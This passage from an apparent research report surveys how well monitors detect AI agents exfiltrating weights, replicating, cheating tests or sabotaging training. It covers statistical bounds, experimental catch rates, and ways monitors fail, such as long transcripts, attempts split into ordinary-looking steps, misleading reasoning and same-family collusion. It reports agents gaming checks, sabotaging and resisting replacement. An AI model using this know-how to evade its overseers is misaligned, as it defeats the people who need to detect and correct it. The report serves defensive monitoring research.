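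But a sample of 100 can be unrepresentative. There is about a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) that all 100 score below the level that 2% of harmless transcripts exceed. So about one developer in eight would end up with a true false-positive rate above 2%, and more than 20,000 false alarms per million instead of 10,000. The chance of a rate above 1% is 37%.

Gao gives a formula for the smallest sample that can support a threshold with 95% confidence. A 5% false-positive rate requires 59 independent harmless cases. By the same formula, 1% requires 299 and 0.01% requires about 30,000. These are minimums because, with so few cases, the developer has to use the highest harmless score as the threshold. One unusual but harmless backup could then raise the threshold above the scores of most real attempts. A larger sample lets the developer set aside a few outliers.

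The harmless transcripts also have to resemble the ones the monitor will review. Gao had 100 harmless cases for one set of tests, enough to support a 10% false-alarm threshold, but the two main probes that used it had false-alarm rates of 19% and 20% on new cases. Gao calculates that chance would produce a result as bad as the 19% less than 0.2% of the time, so the new cases were probably different in kind, a problem that more data from the old source would not have fixed.

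### What it means to find nothing

If a company reviews millions of transcripts and finds no attempts, it can put an upper limit on how common they are. Suppose each transcript has a chance *r* of containing an attempt, and the system catches a share *t* of attempts. The chance of finding nothing in *n* transcripts is (1 − *rt*) to the power of *n*, which is close to *e* to the power of −*nrt* when attempts are rare. This falls to 5% when *nrt* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the attempt rate is:

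*r* = 3/(*nt*)

For ten million transcripts and a detection rate of 0.5, the bound is 3 divided by 5 million, or six attempts per ten million transcripts. Even within this low bound, a company whose agents produced 50 million transcripts a week could have 30 attempts a week.

Medical researchers use the same calculation with *t* = 1 and call it the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a drug trial with 300 patients finds no cases of a side effect, the upper bound on the side effect's rate is 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns readers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero. The formula for monitors accounts for that thoroughness through *t*.

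Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, apply this reasoning to AI systems that search transcripts for flaws in benchmarks. They calculate that if a scanner catches half of all flaws, it must find nothing in about 120 transcripts to rule out a flaw rate above 5%. The formula gives the same answer. Their calculation assumes that transcripts are independent and that human review removes all false positives.

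Independence is a strong assumption for agents. Ten million transcripts may repeat the same few kinds of task, and an agent might attempt to copy itself only in a situation they rarely include. The bound applies to the mixture of models and tasks that produced the transcripts, so a new model or a new kind of work requires new evidence.

The bound depends just as much on *t*. If the monitor catches half of staged attempts but only 5% of real ones, the bound rises from 6 in ten million to 60 in ten million. If the monitor can't detect the agent's method at all, *t* is zero and there is no bound, however many transcripts the company reviews.

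*t* must also account for the later filters and the human review. At a 1% false-positive rate, ten million harmless transcripts produce 100,000 flags, and the company can say it found no attempts only if it has resolved all of them. If reviewers open one flag in a hundred, chosen at random, *t* falls from 0.5 to 0.005 at best, and the bound becomes 600 attempts per ten million transcripts.

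## Detection rates in controlled experiments

Much of the public evidence about *t*, the share of attempts that a system catches, comes from experiments in which researchers instruct an agent to do something forbidden, usually alongside an ordinary job. They also collect runs in which the agent does only the job. A monitor scores all the runs unlabeled, and the researchers count the attempts it catches and the ordinary runs it wrongly flags.

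The main public experiments do not measure how often monitors catch an agent copying its own weights or installing itself on another machine. A few involve agents that move or leak other data. The rest use cheating or sabotage as imperfect stand-ins for replication.

### Agents that move or leak data

Tian and colleagues ran nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, once on each of 52 harmful computer tasks, such as finding private keys or disabling a firewall, for a total of 468 runs. Four monitors (GPT-4o and three versions of Claude Sonnet) judged the runs step by step, and a run counted as caught if the monitor flagged it at any point. The monitors caught 77% on average when they could read the agent's reasoning and its original instruction, and 65% when they saw only its actions. The two averages cover slightly different runs, because the researchers dropped immediate refusals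 from the actions-only test.

In one task, the agent had to copy a user's pictures quietly into an upload folder for a later unauthorised transfer to Google Drive. The monitor flagged the run when it could see the agent's reasoning, which repeated that the transfer should be stealthy. When it saw only the commands, which created a folder and copied image files into it, it judged the run harmless. That verdict is defensible, because nothing had left the machine yet and the same commands could be the start of a backup. The comparison also has a weakness, since the reasoning revealed an instruction that an agent acting on its own initiative would never have received.

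Every task in the experiment was harmful. Without harmless runs, there is no false-positive rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. GPT-4o had the highest average detection rate, 81% with reasoning, but it may have been more likely to flag any run, harmful or not.

Hollinsworth and colleagues report false positives and use two test sets. In one of them, BashArena, three agents (Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Kimi K3) did each of 628 tasks once honestly and once with each of four hidden side tasks, for a total of 3,140 runs per agent. One of the side tasks was to leak passwords, but the headline results pool all four, so they don't give a separate detection rate for the leaks.

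Claude Haiku 5.5 monitored these runs without seeing the agents' reasoning, and scored every fourth step plus the last. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flagged 35% of the steps that came after the Qwen agent had started its side task, while a probe reading the agent's activations flagged 73%, although their AUROCs were almost identical (0.976 and 0.980). For Nemotron, Haiku flagged 51% of such steps and the probe flagged 66%. For Kimi K3, Haiku flagged 48% and the probe flagged 92%.

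These rates are measured per step. The detection rate and the false positive rate could both be much higher per run, because a single flagged step is enough to bring a run to someone's attention.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes tests that government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, the UK and other countries ran together. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, about 2,800 runs in all. Roughly half the tasks concerned leaks of sensitive information, and the rest concerned fraud. In some tasks, a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send private data to a third party.

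Two AI judges and human annotators then rated the runs as safe or unsafe. Depending on the language, the larger judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. For example, when agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask for clarification, the humans rated the runs unsafe because the agents had partly complied, while some of the judges rated them safe because the agents hadn't finished. A monitor that rated runs this way could miss an agent that has read a storage credential but not yet uploaded anything, which is when an alert would be most useful.

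The disagreement rates are not miss rates for leaks, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools, and a judge could disagree with the humans about those failures.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) studies agents that leak credentials. It tests probes, planted decoy credentials and a running count of how much has leaked over a conversation, but it evaluates the running count only on a small synthetic benchmark. An agent trying to exfiltrate model weights may need to steal credentials first. But a monitor that is good at detecting stolen credentials could easily be poor at detecting weight exfiltration, because a password is a short string and a frontier model's weights can fill terabytes.

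### Weight theft and replication

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses a statistical test on a model's responses, rather than a review of transcripts, to detect stolen weights. In experiments, the test raised no false alarms on 1,000 resampled streams of harmless responses. For some leaks, detection depended on the model and on how fast the data was leaving. The results have little relevance to an agent that uploads a checkpoint from the command line, because the weights would not pass through the model's responses.

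RepliBench and Palisade's hacking tests measured whether agents could replicate, not whether a monitor would detect it. Their transcripts would be well suited to a detection experiment. Several monitors could be run over Palisade's successful runs and over harmless runs in which an agent moves a model server to a new machine for a legitimate reason. The harmless runs would probably be harder to assemble, because they have to resemble replication closely enough to be mistaken for it.

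For now, any detection rate for replication is a guess based on other behaviour. The rate may well be higher than for subtle sabotage, since each stage of replication gives the monitor another chance to detect it. But each stage can also resemble harmless activity, so the false-positive rate could be higher too.

### Cheating and sabotage as stand-ins

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,632 runs in which an agent cheated on a command-line task and 2,352 honest runs. The agents were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The 331 tasks had automatic checks that an agent could pass without solving the task as intended, and the researchers told the agents to look for ways to do so. At a 5% false-positive rate, GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, caught 82% of the cheating runs when it could read the agents' full reasoning and 44% when it saw only their actions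 and the outputs.

Cheating may be harder than weight theft to recognise from actions alone. In 2,243 of the runs, the agent's solution passed the tests but contained no meaningful logic, which a monitor can spot only if it understands what the task required. Stealing weights requires reading particular files and sending out a great deal of data, which leaves more specific evidence. The 44% may therefore be pessimistic for weight theft. But the 5% false-positive rate may be optimistic, because the honest runs were ordinary solutions to the same kind of task and included nothing as easily mistaken for theft as a nightly backup of model weights.

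METR published a set of monitorability tests in January 2026. In each run, an agent worked on one of six main tasks, most of them software problems, while secretly attempting one of nine small side tasks. The side tasks ranged from copying a line of text into a file to installing a package with a known security flaw. Each monitor's threshold allowed 5% false positives. In runs where GPT-5 completed the side task, the monitors caught it an average of 52% of the time when they couldn't see its reasoning and 80% when they could. METR first published a much wider gap and corrected it to these figures in July 2026.

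The averages combine tasks with different detection rates. GPT-5 as monitor caught nearly every run with the clearer and longer extra tasks, and its misses were mostly on tasks that left little trace in the transcript. Replication is closer to the longer tasks. Monitors also fairly often described the extra work correctly but did not rate it suspicious enough to flag. Instructions that specify which actions are serious might prevent some of these misses, and they are easier to write for a monitor aimed at self-exfiltration than for one looking for anything unusual.

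METR's numbers are rough. METR used about 120 harmless runs to set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, so the threshold depended on about six runs. The widest confidence intervals spanned about 50 percentage points.

*SHADE-Arena*, a 2025 study of sabotage by Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, tested how well monitors could tell harmless runs from runs with hidden side tasks, one of which was emailing out a secret key. The best monitor tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.87.

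In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reused 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios, with 700 runs for each of nine agents. On the runs of their largest Qwen agent, the strongest text monitor reached an AUROC of 0.977 without seeing the agent's reasoning. Monitors have very likely improved since 2025, but this score isn't directly comparable to the 2025 score because the agents were different and the newer study scored single steps instead of whole runs.

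In the newer study, which monitor performs better can also depend on the chosen false-positive rate. With Nemotron-3 Ultra as the agent, the best probe flagged 46% of the relevant steps at a 1% false-positive rate and 79% at 5%. The text monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, had no usable threshold at 1% but flagged 89% at 5%. A company that can review many false alarms might reasonably prefer the text monitor for this agent, while one that can't would need the probe.

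*RSI Control* (Zhou and Sehwag, 2026) tested three monitors on attempts by six agents to sabotage another model's training. At a 2% false-positive rate, the monitors caught between 56% and 81% of the successful attempts. Of the 374 attempts, 180 succeeded, so each percentage is based on fewer than 200 runs. This kind of sabotage is probably harder to recognise than weight theft, because the damage is inside a trained model and there may be no outside address or unusual transfer.

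### Reasoning visible or hidden

Four of these studies ran monitors both with and without the agent's reasoning.

| Study | Agents | False-positive rate | Caught with reasoning | Caught without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | Three models, cheating | 5% | 82% | 44% |
| METR | GPT-5, extra tasks | 5% | 80% | 52% |
| METR | Claude Sonnet 4.5, extra tasks | 5% | 78% | 72% |
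| Zhou and Sehwag | GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, sabotage | 2% | 91–99% | 64–87% |
| Tian and colleagues | Nine models, harmful requests | Not measured | 77% | 65% |

Seeing the agent's reasoning helped the monitor in every row, but by very different amounts. The gain was smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, but had GPT-5's in full. METR suggests that the summaries might explain the small gain, as might the high catch rate without reasoning. If the summaries are the cause, an outside tester who receives only summaries will benefit less from them than the developer does from the full text.

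The largest gain, in *Terminal Wrench*, may be somewhat misleading. The honest runs have the same average suspicion score, 0.18, whether or not the cheating runs include reasoning, which suggests that the researchers removed the reasoning only from the cheating runs. A monitor in a real system without access to reasoning would read harmless runs without it too, so the threshold might be different, and the true detection rate at 5% could be higher or lower than 44%.

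In the same experiment, GPT-5.4 caught 62% when the agent's reasoning was kept but no longer mentioned cheating. So roughly half of the benefit of including reasoning came from explicit statements about cheating. The rest came from other commentary, which presumably helped the monitor follow what the agent was doing.

An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Tian and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to overheat a computer's processor until the machine shut down. A monitor that saw only the commands flagged them as harmful, but one that also saw the reasoning classified them as a legitimate stress test. When Mistral Large 2 was the agent, all four monitors had slightly higher detection rates without the reasoning, although the excluded refusals may account for some of the difference.

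How much an agent's reasoning helps a monitor detect self-exfiltration probably depends on why the agent is doing it. The reasoning should help a great deal if it discusses avoiding replacement, as o1's did in Apollo's scenario. It would help much less if the agent uploads a checkpoint because the disk is full, and might even lead the monitor to classify the upload as harmless.

### Weaker and stronger monitors

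To compare monitors fairly, Zhou and Sehwag tested three on the same agents and runs. GPT-5.6 Luna was the cheap monitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the mid-tier one, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the one they ranked strongest. When the monitors read actions and outputs, Luna caught 56% of the successful sabotage, Flash 81% and Sol 72%. Luna therefore missed more than twice as much as Flash. Although Flash caught the most, Sol had the highest AUROC, at 0.94 against 0.92 for Flash.

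If a company finds no attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of attempts that would be about 45% higher with Luna's detection rate than with Flash's.

A cheaper monitor with a lower detection rate can be the better choice if it lets a company check more transcripts. Suppose one company runs a monitor with Luna's detection rate (56%) on every transcript, and another runs one with Flash's (81%) on a random sample. The second company has to sample at least 69% of its transcripts to catch as many attempts (0.56 divided by 0.81). If its monitor cost five times as much per transcript and the budget covered only a fifth of them, it would catch 16% of all attempts, compared with 56% for the first company. This calculation ignores false alarms, which would also be five times as numerous with full coverage.

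Letting the cheap monitor, Luna, read an agent's reasoning can improve detection more than switching to a stronger monitor. For the two agents whose reasoning was available, Luna detected 64% of attempts without the reasoning and 91% with it. Flash detected 87% of the same attempts without the reasoning, and Sol 81%. A developer with access to its own agents' reasoning would therefore want to give it to the monitor before paying for a stronger one, at least while the reasoning remains informative.

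METR compared a wider range of models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and found that more capable monitors caught more. It ranked models by time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. When the monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the share of uncaught runs tended to rise with the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's. If this holds more generally, an unchanged monitor will become less effective each time a company upgrades its agents. The weakest models did poorly partly because some transcripts were too long for them to read, and METR counted these as unflagged.

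Strong models may differ little as monitors. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed comparably with a variety of basic prompts. However, one of its sets of transcripts had a median of only 12 turns, and monitors might differ more on harder transcripts.

Newer models do not always catch more. In the experiment by Tian and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 78% on average with reasoning and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 72%. Without a false-positive rate, we cannot tell whether the older model was more accurate or just more likely to flag anything. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, the larger judge agreed with humans more often than the smaller one, but the smaller judge's developer says it supports only English, and eight of the nine languages in the exercise were not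 English.

Capable models can also fail as monitors by refusing to score steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to score 21,720 steps by the Qwen agent. It refused to score 3,434 of them (16%), mostly under Anthropic's policy on cybersecurity content. It refused about half of the steps that followed the start of a side task and about 5% of the harmless ones.

Opus's performance as a monitor depends heavily on how the developer handles these refusals. If the software treats a refusal as "not suspicious", Opus does no better than guessing. If it treats a refusal as an alarm, the monitor works much better but can't reach a 1% false-positive rate, because it refuses too many harmless steps. A monitor for self-replication would face the same problem, since its transcripts will often involve stolen credentials and break-ins. An AI company could presumably relax the filter for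 its own monitors, but an outside tester may not be able to.

Coarse scores cause a similar problem. On BashArena, between 4.6% and 11.9% of the harmless steps received the maximum score from GPT-6.1 Sol or triggered its provider's block. No threshold could separate those steps from the worst ones, so Sol couldn't achieve a false positive rate of 1% or even 2%, despite AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96.

### What staged attempts cannot show

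In nearly all of these experiments, an instruction prompted the bad behaviour, so they can't show how often agents would misbehave unprompted. The international exercise is a partial exception because it also included vague but harmless requests that could lead a careless agent to leak data.

The instruction may also change the transcript. An agent with a secret assignment is likely to mention it while reasoning, as the agent copying pictures did, which makes the attempt easier to detect. METR notes that its agents were not optimised for the tests and that few tried interesting strategies, so it is unclear how well the results would hold for more careful agents. Unprompted attempts could also be easier to catch in some cases, because an agent that does not treat an upload as wrong has no reason to hide it.

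Most of the studies count only successful attempts, so the published detection rates don't show how many failed attempts a monitor would flag. Leaving out failures is sensible for a benchmark, because a monitor shouldn't lose points for ignoring an attempt that never got started. But it would be extremely important for a company to know about a failed attempt at self-exfiltration, and Anthropic, in its case for relying on monitoring, assumes that a model would fail visibly many times before it succeeded.

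The experiments also have fewer distinct scenarios than transcripts. The 700 SHADE-Arena runs per agent come from 14 scenarios, and METR's runs combine six main tasks with nine extra ones. A monitor that happens to be good at one scenario will be credited for every repetition of it. No scenario has an agent move a large model between machines.

Finally, the experiments allow far more false alarms than a company could tolerate. Anthropic flags one or two of every thousand transcripts, so its false-positive rate can't be much above 0.2%, while METR and *Terminal Wrench* allowed 5%. The SHADE-Arena results give some idea of how much a stricter threshold would reduce detection. For the largest Qwen agent, the best probe flagged 73% of the relevant steps at a 1% false-positive rate, 83% at 2% and 94% at 5%. A straight line in log-odds through the 1% and 5% results predicts 85% at 2%, close to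 the measured value. Extended to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it predicts that the probe would flag only about 20% of the relevant steps.

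## Long transcripts, subtle steps and work shared among agents

A monitor can miss an attempt even when it receives every relevant line of the record. The incriminating step may be deep inside a very long run, each step may look ordinary on its own, or the evidence may be spread across several transcripts, none of which looks suspicious by itself. Most experiments so far have avoided these problems by putting the whole attempt in one fairly short run.

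### A clue deep in a long run

Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but those in earlier monitoring tests rarely exceeded 100,000. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors on longer transcripts. In one test, an agent disabled a firewall without permission. The monitors missed this 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity were added before it as when they read the same transcript without the addition.

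A monitor that missed 3% of attempts in short transcripts would still catch 94% in long ones if its miss rate doubled, but only 10% if the rate rose thirtyfold.

The monitors also missed some blatant actions, including single commands that sent a user's data to an outside address. Of the actions tested, these were the most similar to uploading model weights. Detection was worst when the action was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall run and 100,000 after it, a monitor that answered without extended reasoning caught only 5% of cases. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better.

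The remedies Martin and Roger tried recovered only part of the loss. Reminding the monitor after every tool call to look for dangerous actions helped with the blatant commands, but not with firewall cases that had 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. Checking the run at more points helped because the monitor could see the action while it was still recent, though it required more rereading. Training GPT-4.1 on planted one-line attacks greatly improved its results on similar attacks, but produced no statistically significant gain on the subtler ones.

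In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found problems with much shorter transcripts. They used a SHADE-Arena task in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out how much the user owes her friends and pays them. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, rated how suspicious each transcript was on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers tested four kinds of violation and paired each harmful transcript with a harmless one that differed only in the violation.

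| Test | What the monitor has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Find the correct detail earlier in the transcript and compare | The agent pays an email address one letter different from the friend's |
| Tracking | Work out whom a role refers to | The user asks to pay the logistics lead, Jake, and the agent pays Olivia |
| Structuring | Add up separate actions | The agent makes three payments of $3,100 in place of a forbidden $9,500 |
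| Constraints | Apply a rule despite distractions | The user allows payments only for the resort, and the agent uses the dining budget |

The retrieval test is meant to represent exfiltration. A monitor needs the same skill to notice that an upload's destination differs slightly from the approved backup address, which may have appeared hundreds of steps earlier.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless twins nearly vanished in transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens. It shrank most sharply for retrieval and structuring. Tracking and constraints had small gaps even in short transcripts, so length can't be the main reason for those failures. The gap shrank partly because long harmless transcripts also received high scores, so lowering the threshold would mostly add false alarms.

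Yang and colleagues then split the job between two models. One extracted the relevant facts into a ledger, in neutral language, and the other judged only the ledger. This restored a gap of more than 1.5 points on most of the tests beyond 50,000 tokens. However, the researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, so they had already specified what sort of facts the first model should collect. The weakest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little from this split on the harder tests.

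Newer models probably handle 50,000 tokens better, but Martin and Roger's results suggest that the problem reappears at greater lengths. A company should measure its monitor's detection rate on transcripts as long as its real ones. For example, a monitor that misses 10% of attempts in short transcripts would miss half of those in long ones if its miss rate rose fivefold.

### Repeating an attempt and splitting one

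An agent that repeats a whole attempt gives the monitor more chances to catch it. If the monitor catches each attempt with probability *p*, and the detections are independent, its chance of catching at least one of *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Even if *p* is only 30%, the chance after ten attempts is 97%.

It's different when *k* is the number of steps in a single attempt. Suppose a monitor has an alert threshold of 80 out of 100 and would score the whole attempt 95. If it reads the attempt's eight steps separately and scores each about 20, no step triggers an alert. If the steps look exactly like harmless ones, the monitor flags each only at its false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.1% per step, it has about a 0.8% chance of flagging at least one of the eight.

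The agent need not be hiding anything for this to happen, since each stage of replication resembles ordinary engineering.

Adding up the scores recovers some of the lost evidence. Eight steps at 20 points make 160, twice the threshold. But if harmless steps average 5 points, a harmless run also reaches the 80-point threshold after 16 steps, so the developer has to compare each total with the total expected from a harmless run of the same length.

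A slightly more realistic example shows how large the gain can be. Suppose harmless steps score 20 on average and steps in an attempt score 25, both with a standard deviation of 10. Assume that scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the developer sets each threshold so that 1% of harmless runs trigger an alert.

| Score the monitor uses | Run | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single step | 25 steps, all part of the attempt | 5% |
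| Total of all steps | 25 steps, all part of the attempt | 57% |
| Total of all steps | 1,000 steps, 25 of them part of the attempt | 3% |

The total works well in the shorter run because the attempt adds 125 points, while chance typically moves a harmless total by only about 50. In the run of 1,000 steps, chance typically moves the total by about 316 points, which is enough to hide the same 125. Combining evidence therefore helps only if the monitor adds up the right steps.

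It also causes more false alarms, because legitimate work can look slightly suspicious throughout. An approved transfer of a model to a new cluster might also average 25 points per step, and the monitor would flag 57% of such transfers. If they made up 1% of harmless runs, the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to about 1.6%, or nearly 6,000 extra false alarms per million runs. Raising the threshold to remove them would also make the monitor miss more real attempts.

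### Picking out the steps that belong together

To help a monitor find suspicious steps, *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software to record what each command did and to link steps that touched the same file, package or outside address. For example, it connects the step that writes a file with a much later step that runs it. Security scanners add warnings about risky patterns, and a further check marks actions that the user's task doesn't call for. The monitor reads the transcript with these notes, picks out suspicious steps and then scores only those.

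The researchers tested six inexpensive monitors on 1,037 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to carry out hidden side tasks, such as stealing credentials. The cases were deliberately difficult, with the agent's reasoning removed. The notes raised the AUROC of all six monitors. At a 5% false-positive rate, five of the six caught the most attempts with the notes.

They also sorted 1,200 misses that occurred without the notes. In 621 of them, the monitor did not notice the harmful action, and in 34 it found only part of a distributed attempt. Better searching won't fix the other 545, in which the monitor described the harmful behaviour but accepted an innocent explanation or gave too low a score. With the notes, the monitor caught 305 of the 1,200, so it still missed about three-quarters.

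TRACE takes a similar approach without relying on shared files. According to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), it works through a long transcript in a loop of triage, inspection and judgement, and its developers tested it on SHADE-Arena. A loop should suit evidence that is spread out, since the monitor can go back to look for related steps after it finds a suspicious one. But the first triage still has to find something suspicious, and it may have nothing to start from if every step looks ordinary.

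Tracking suspicious changes from one step to the next can work better than giving a monitor more history. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks spread over several pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Adding a tracker that followed suspicious build-up across requests reduced the share of gradual attacks that evaded detection from 93% to 47%. Monitors that only saw more of the accumulated changes did substantially worse.

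### Evidence in several transcripts

Self-replication tends to spread evidence across transcripts, because a new copy of an agent starts its own transcript, if the copy is recorded at all. Subagents also split the evidence when one rents a machine and another installs software on it. A monitor that reads each transcript separately can judge every one correctly, find nothing worth flagging, and so miss the combined attempt.

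The best measurements come from research on people who misuse AI, so they are only a rough guide to agents sharing work. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) studied harmful projects split across separate conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 44.6% of the projects. The paper's own system groups conversations by user ID and checks off harmful components, such as a fake login form, from a list as each user obtains them. It raises an alert when enough are checked off. This system caught 75.0%, with almost the same precision on the test set.

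Accounts are less useful for grouping agents inside a company, because hundreds of unrelated runs might share one service account and agents that work together might use different ones. Grouping by machine would connect an agent that installs a model server with one that later schedules the server's restarts, but it would miss a copy on a machine the company doesn't monitor. Shared files and credentials are more specific, though some files are so widely used that they would connect thousands of harmless runs. Unsanctioned meeting places are also more specific, such as the message board that about 1,200 agents used around the time of July's break-in at Hugging Face.

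*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups transcripts with similar content across accounts. An ordinary monitor scores each new piece of activity. When the highest scores in a group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the group's most suspicious items together. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review that none would trigger alone.

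The system improved detection modestly. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of cyberattacks at a 1.47% false-positive rate, while the ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same rate. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% at false-positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%, while the ordinary monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. The advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and a company looking for rare replication attempts might have 100,000 harmless transcripts for each one that contains an attempt.

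Comparing every transcript with every other would take about 500 billion comparisons for a million transcripts. If software compares each transcript with 1,000 cluster summaries instead, it makes only a billion. Brown and colleagues report little added delay for about 99% of requests, because the language model reads across transcripts only occasionally. In their system, however, ambiguous items could stay in a cluster's memory and cause repeated false alarms, and related activity could end up in separate clusters.

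Human review may be the larger burden. If a monitor flags a group of 100 transcripts, a reviewer may have to read many of them to find out whether the agents were working together. People at Anthropic were reading about 50 transcripts a week, so one such group could take two weeks. A company could reduce the reading by having the monitor cite the few steps that connect the transcripts, but the reviewer would then depend on the monitor's selection.

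### Checking the transcript against other logs

Some attempts leave transcripts that look just like legitimate work, however carefully a monitor reads them. Xu gives an exact limit for any monitor that reads one transcript. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad transcripts it flags and the share of harmless ones it passes, and it can be no higher than:

½ + ½ × TV

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how different the two kinds of transcript are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. If thefts of weights and approved backups produced identical transcripts, no monitor could do better than 50%, the same as guessing. Only more information, such as a record of who owns the destination, would help.

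Network logs can supply some of that information. A transcript might describe an upload of test results while the log shows two terabytes being sent to an unknown address. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* notes that TRACE and similar monitors use only the application's own record of tool calls and results. None of them pairs that record with the operating system's log of the same session, so it is hard to tell from their results how much a second log would add.

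Extra information is more useful to a monitor when it comes with instructions for using it. Xu tested whether models could detect when an assistant had shown a customer somebody else's data. Models given the customer's true stored value, but no instructions for comparing it with the answer, scored 68.2% on average. All six models scored 100% when they also received an explicit comparison rule. For self-exfiltration, this suggests giving the monitor specific checks, such as whether the destination in the network log matches the approved one, instead of just appending the log to the transcript.

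Checking more things also produces more false alarms. If ten logs each disagree harmlessly with the transcript in 5% of runs, and the disagreements are independent, at least one will disagree in about 40% of runs. When Xu compared repeated runs of the same request, checking only the field the customer had asked about missed 98.6% of leaks that appeared elsewhere in the answer, while treating any difference as a leak flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. Checking a few details that rarely differ for harmless reasons, such as destination and total bytes sent, would probably be more useful than searching for every discrepancy.

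### Whether summaries lose the clue

The main objection to running summaries is that they may drop a detail that matters later. Isak and Dressman argue that nobody can know in advance which harmless-looking fragment will become important. In their test of a system that kept only the 20 most suspicious messages, detection fell from 59% to 43% when repeated messages filled its memory.

Neutral wording in a summary can also be a problem. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the ledger sometimes listed the split payments so neutrally that the second model failed to recognise the pattern. In those cases, the ledger included the facts but not enough context for the model to see why they mattered.

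But monitors that read everything also miss attacks, and they can miss more than monitors that keep only a selection. In Isak and Dressman's main test, the monitor with a 20-message memory caught 72.0% of the split projects, compared with 44.6% for the monitor that read each conversation in full but separately. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared a monitor that kept 50 selected fragments with one that read all the sessions joined together. The full-log monitor's detection rate fell by about half when the attacks became visible only across sessions, even though the text fitted easily within its input limit. The monitor with the small memory had the highest detection rate on both sets of attacks. This is early evidence, since each set had only 54 scenarios and all the monitors were Claude models.

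A developer can also limit what a summary loses by keeping the original transcripts and linking each summary entry to the step it came from. The monitor can then reopen the original text when a later event makes an old detail relevant. Explicit lists of credentials, addresses and processes help too, because the model doesn't have to judge whether each item is suspicious before recording it.

A checklist like Isak and Dressman's would suit replication fairly well, since the main stages are known in advance. If one agent's transcript showed it obtaining weights and another's showed it installing them, the combined checklist would include both. But an infrastructure team's agents might legitimately complete every stage in an ordinary week, so the checklist would have to record whether each action was approved. It would still miss unanticipated routes to replication.

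## When the monitor and the agent are related models

AI companies mostly review their agents' transcripts with models they built themselves. Anthropic's monitors for Mythos Preview ran on an older Claude, and OpenAI has used its strongest models to review its internal coding agents. A same-family monitor is either the same model as the agent or one with closely related training. It is often the most capable monitor a company has, and using it keeps confidential transcripts in-house. But it might judge the agent more leniently than another monitor would, or miss the same things the agent misses. Critics often call this collusion, a word that covers several different failures.

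### Collusion, leniency and shared blind spots

Suppose an agent uploads its own weights to an outside server and the monitor gives the transcript a low suspicion score. The monitor may have recognised the theft and deliberately let it pass, which is collusion in the strict sense. It may have been lenient because the agent's reasoning resembled its own and so seemed sensible. Or the two models may share a weakness that kept both from identifying the server as external.

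A detection rate can't separate these explanations, but they predict different things when a tester changes the conditions.

| Explanation | What the low score should depend on | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Whether the monitor expects people to check its verdict, and what a flag would do to the agent | Show the same staged attempt with and without signs that people will check |
| Leniency | How the agent's reasoning is worded, or whether the action looks like the monitor's own | Keep the commands, but paraphrase the reasoning or move everything into a new conversation |
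| Shared blind spot | What the monitor knows and can work out | Ask directly about the upload, and see whether an unrelated model of similar ability notices it |

Different causes can produce the same test results. A colluding monitor that recognises related models by their style would also become stricter after a paraphrase, and one that suspects a test might behave well throughout. If the monitor's written reasoning describes the upload accurately but the monitor still scores it low, a blind spot is unlikely, though the monitor could still be lenient or colluding.

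### Would a monitor protect a relative?

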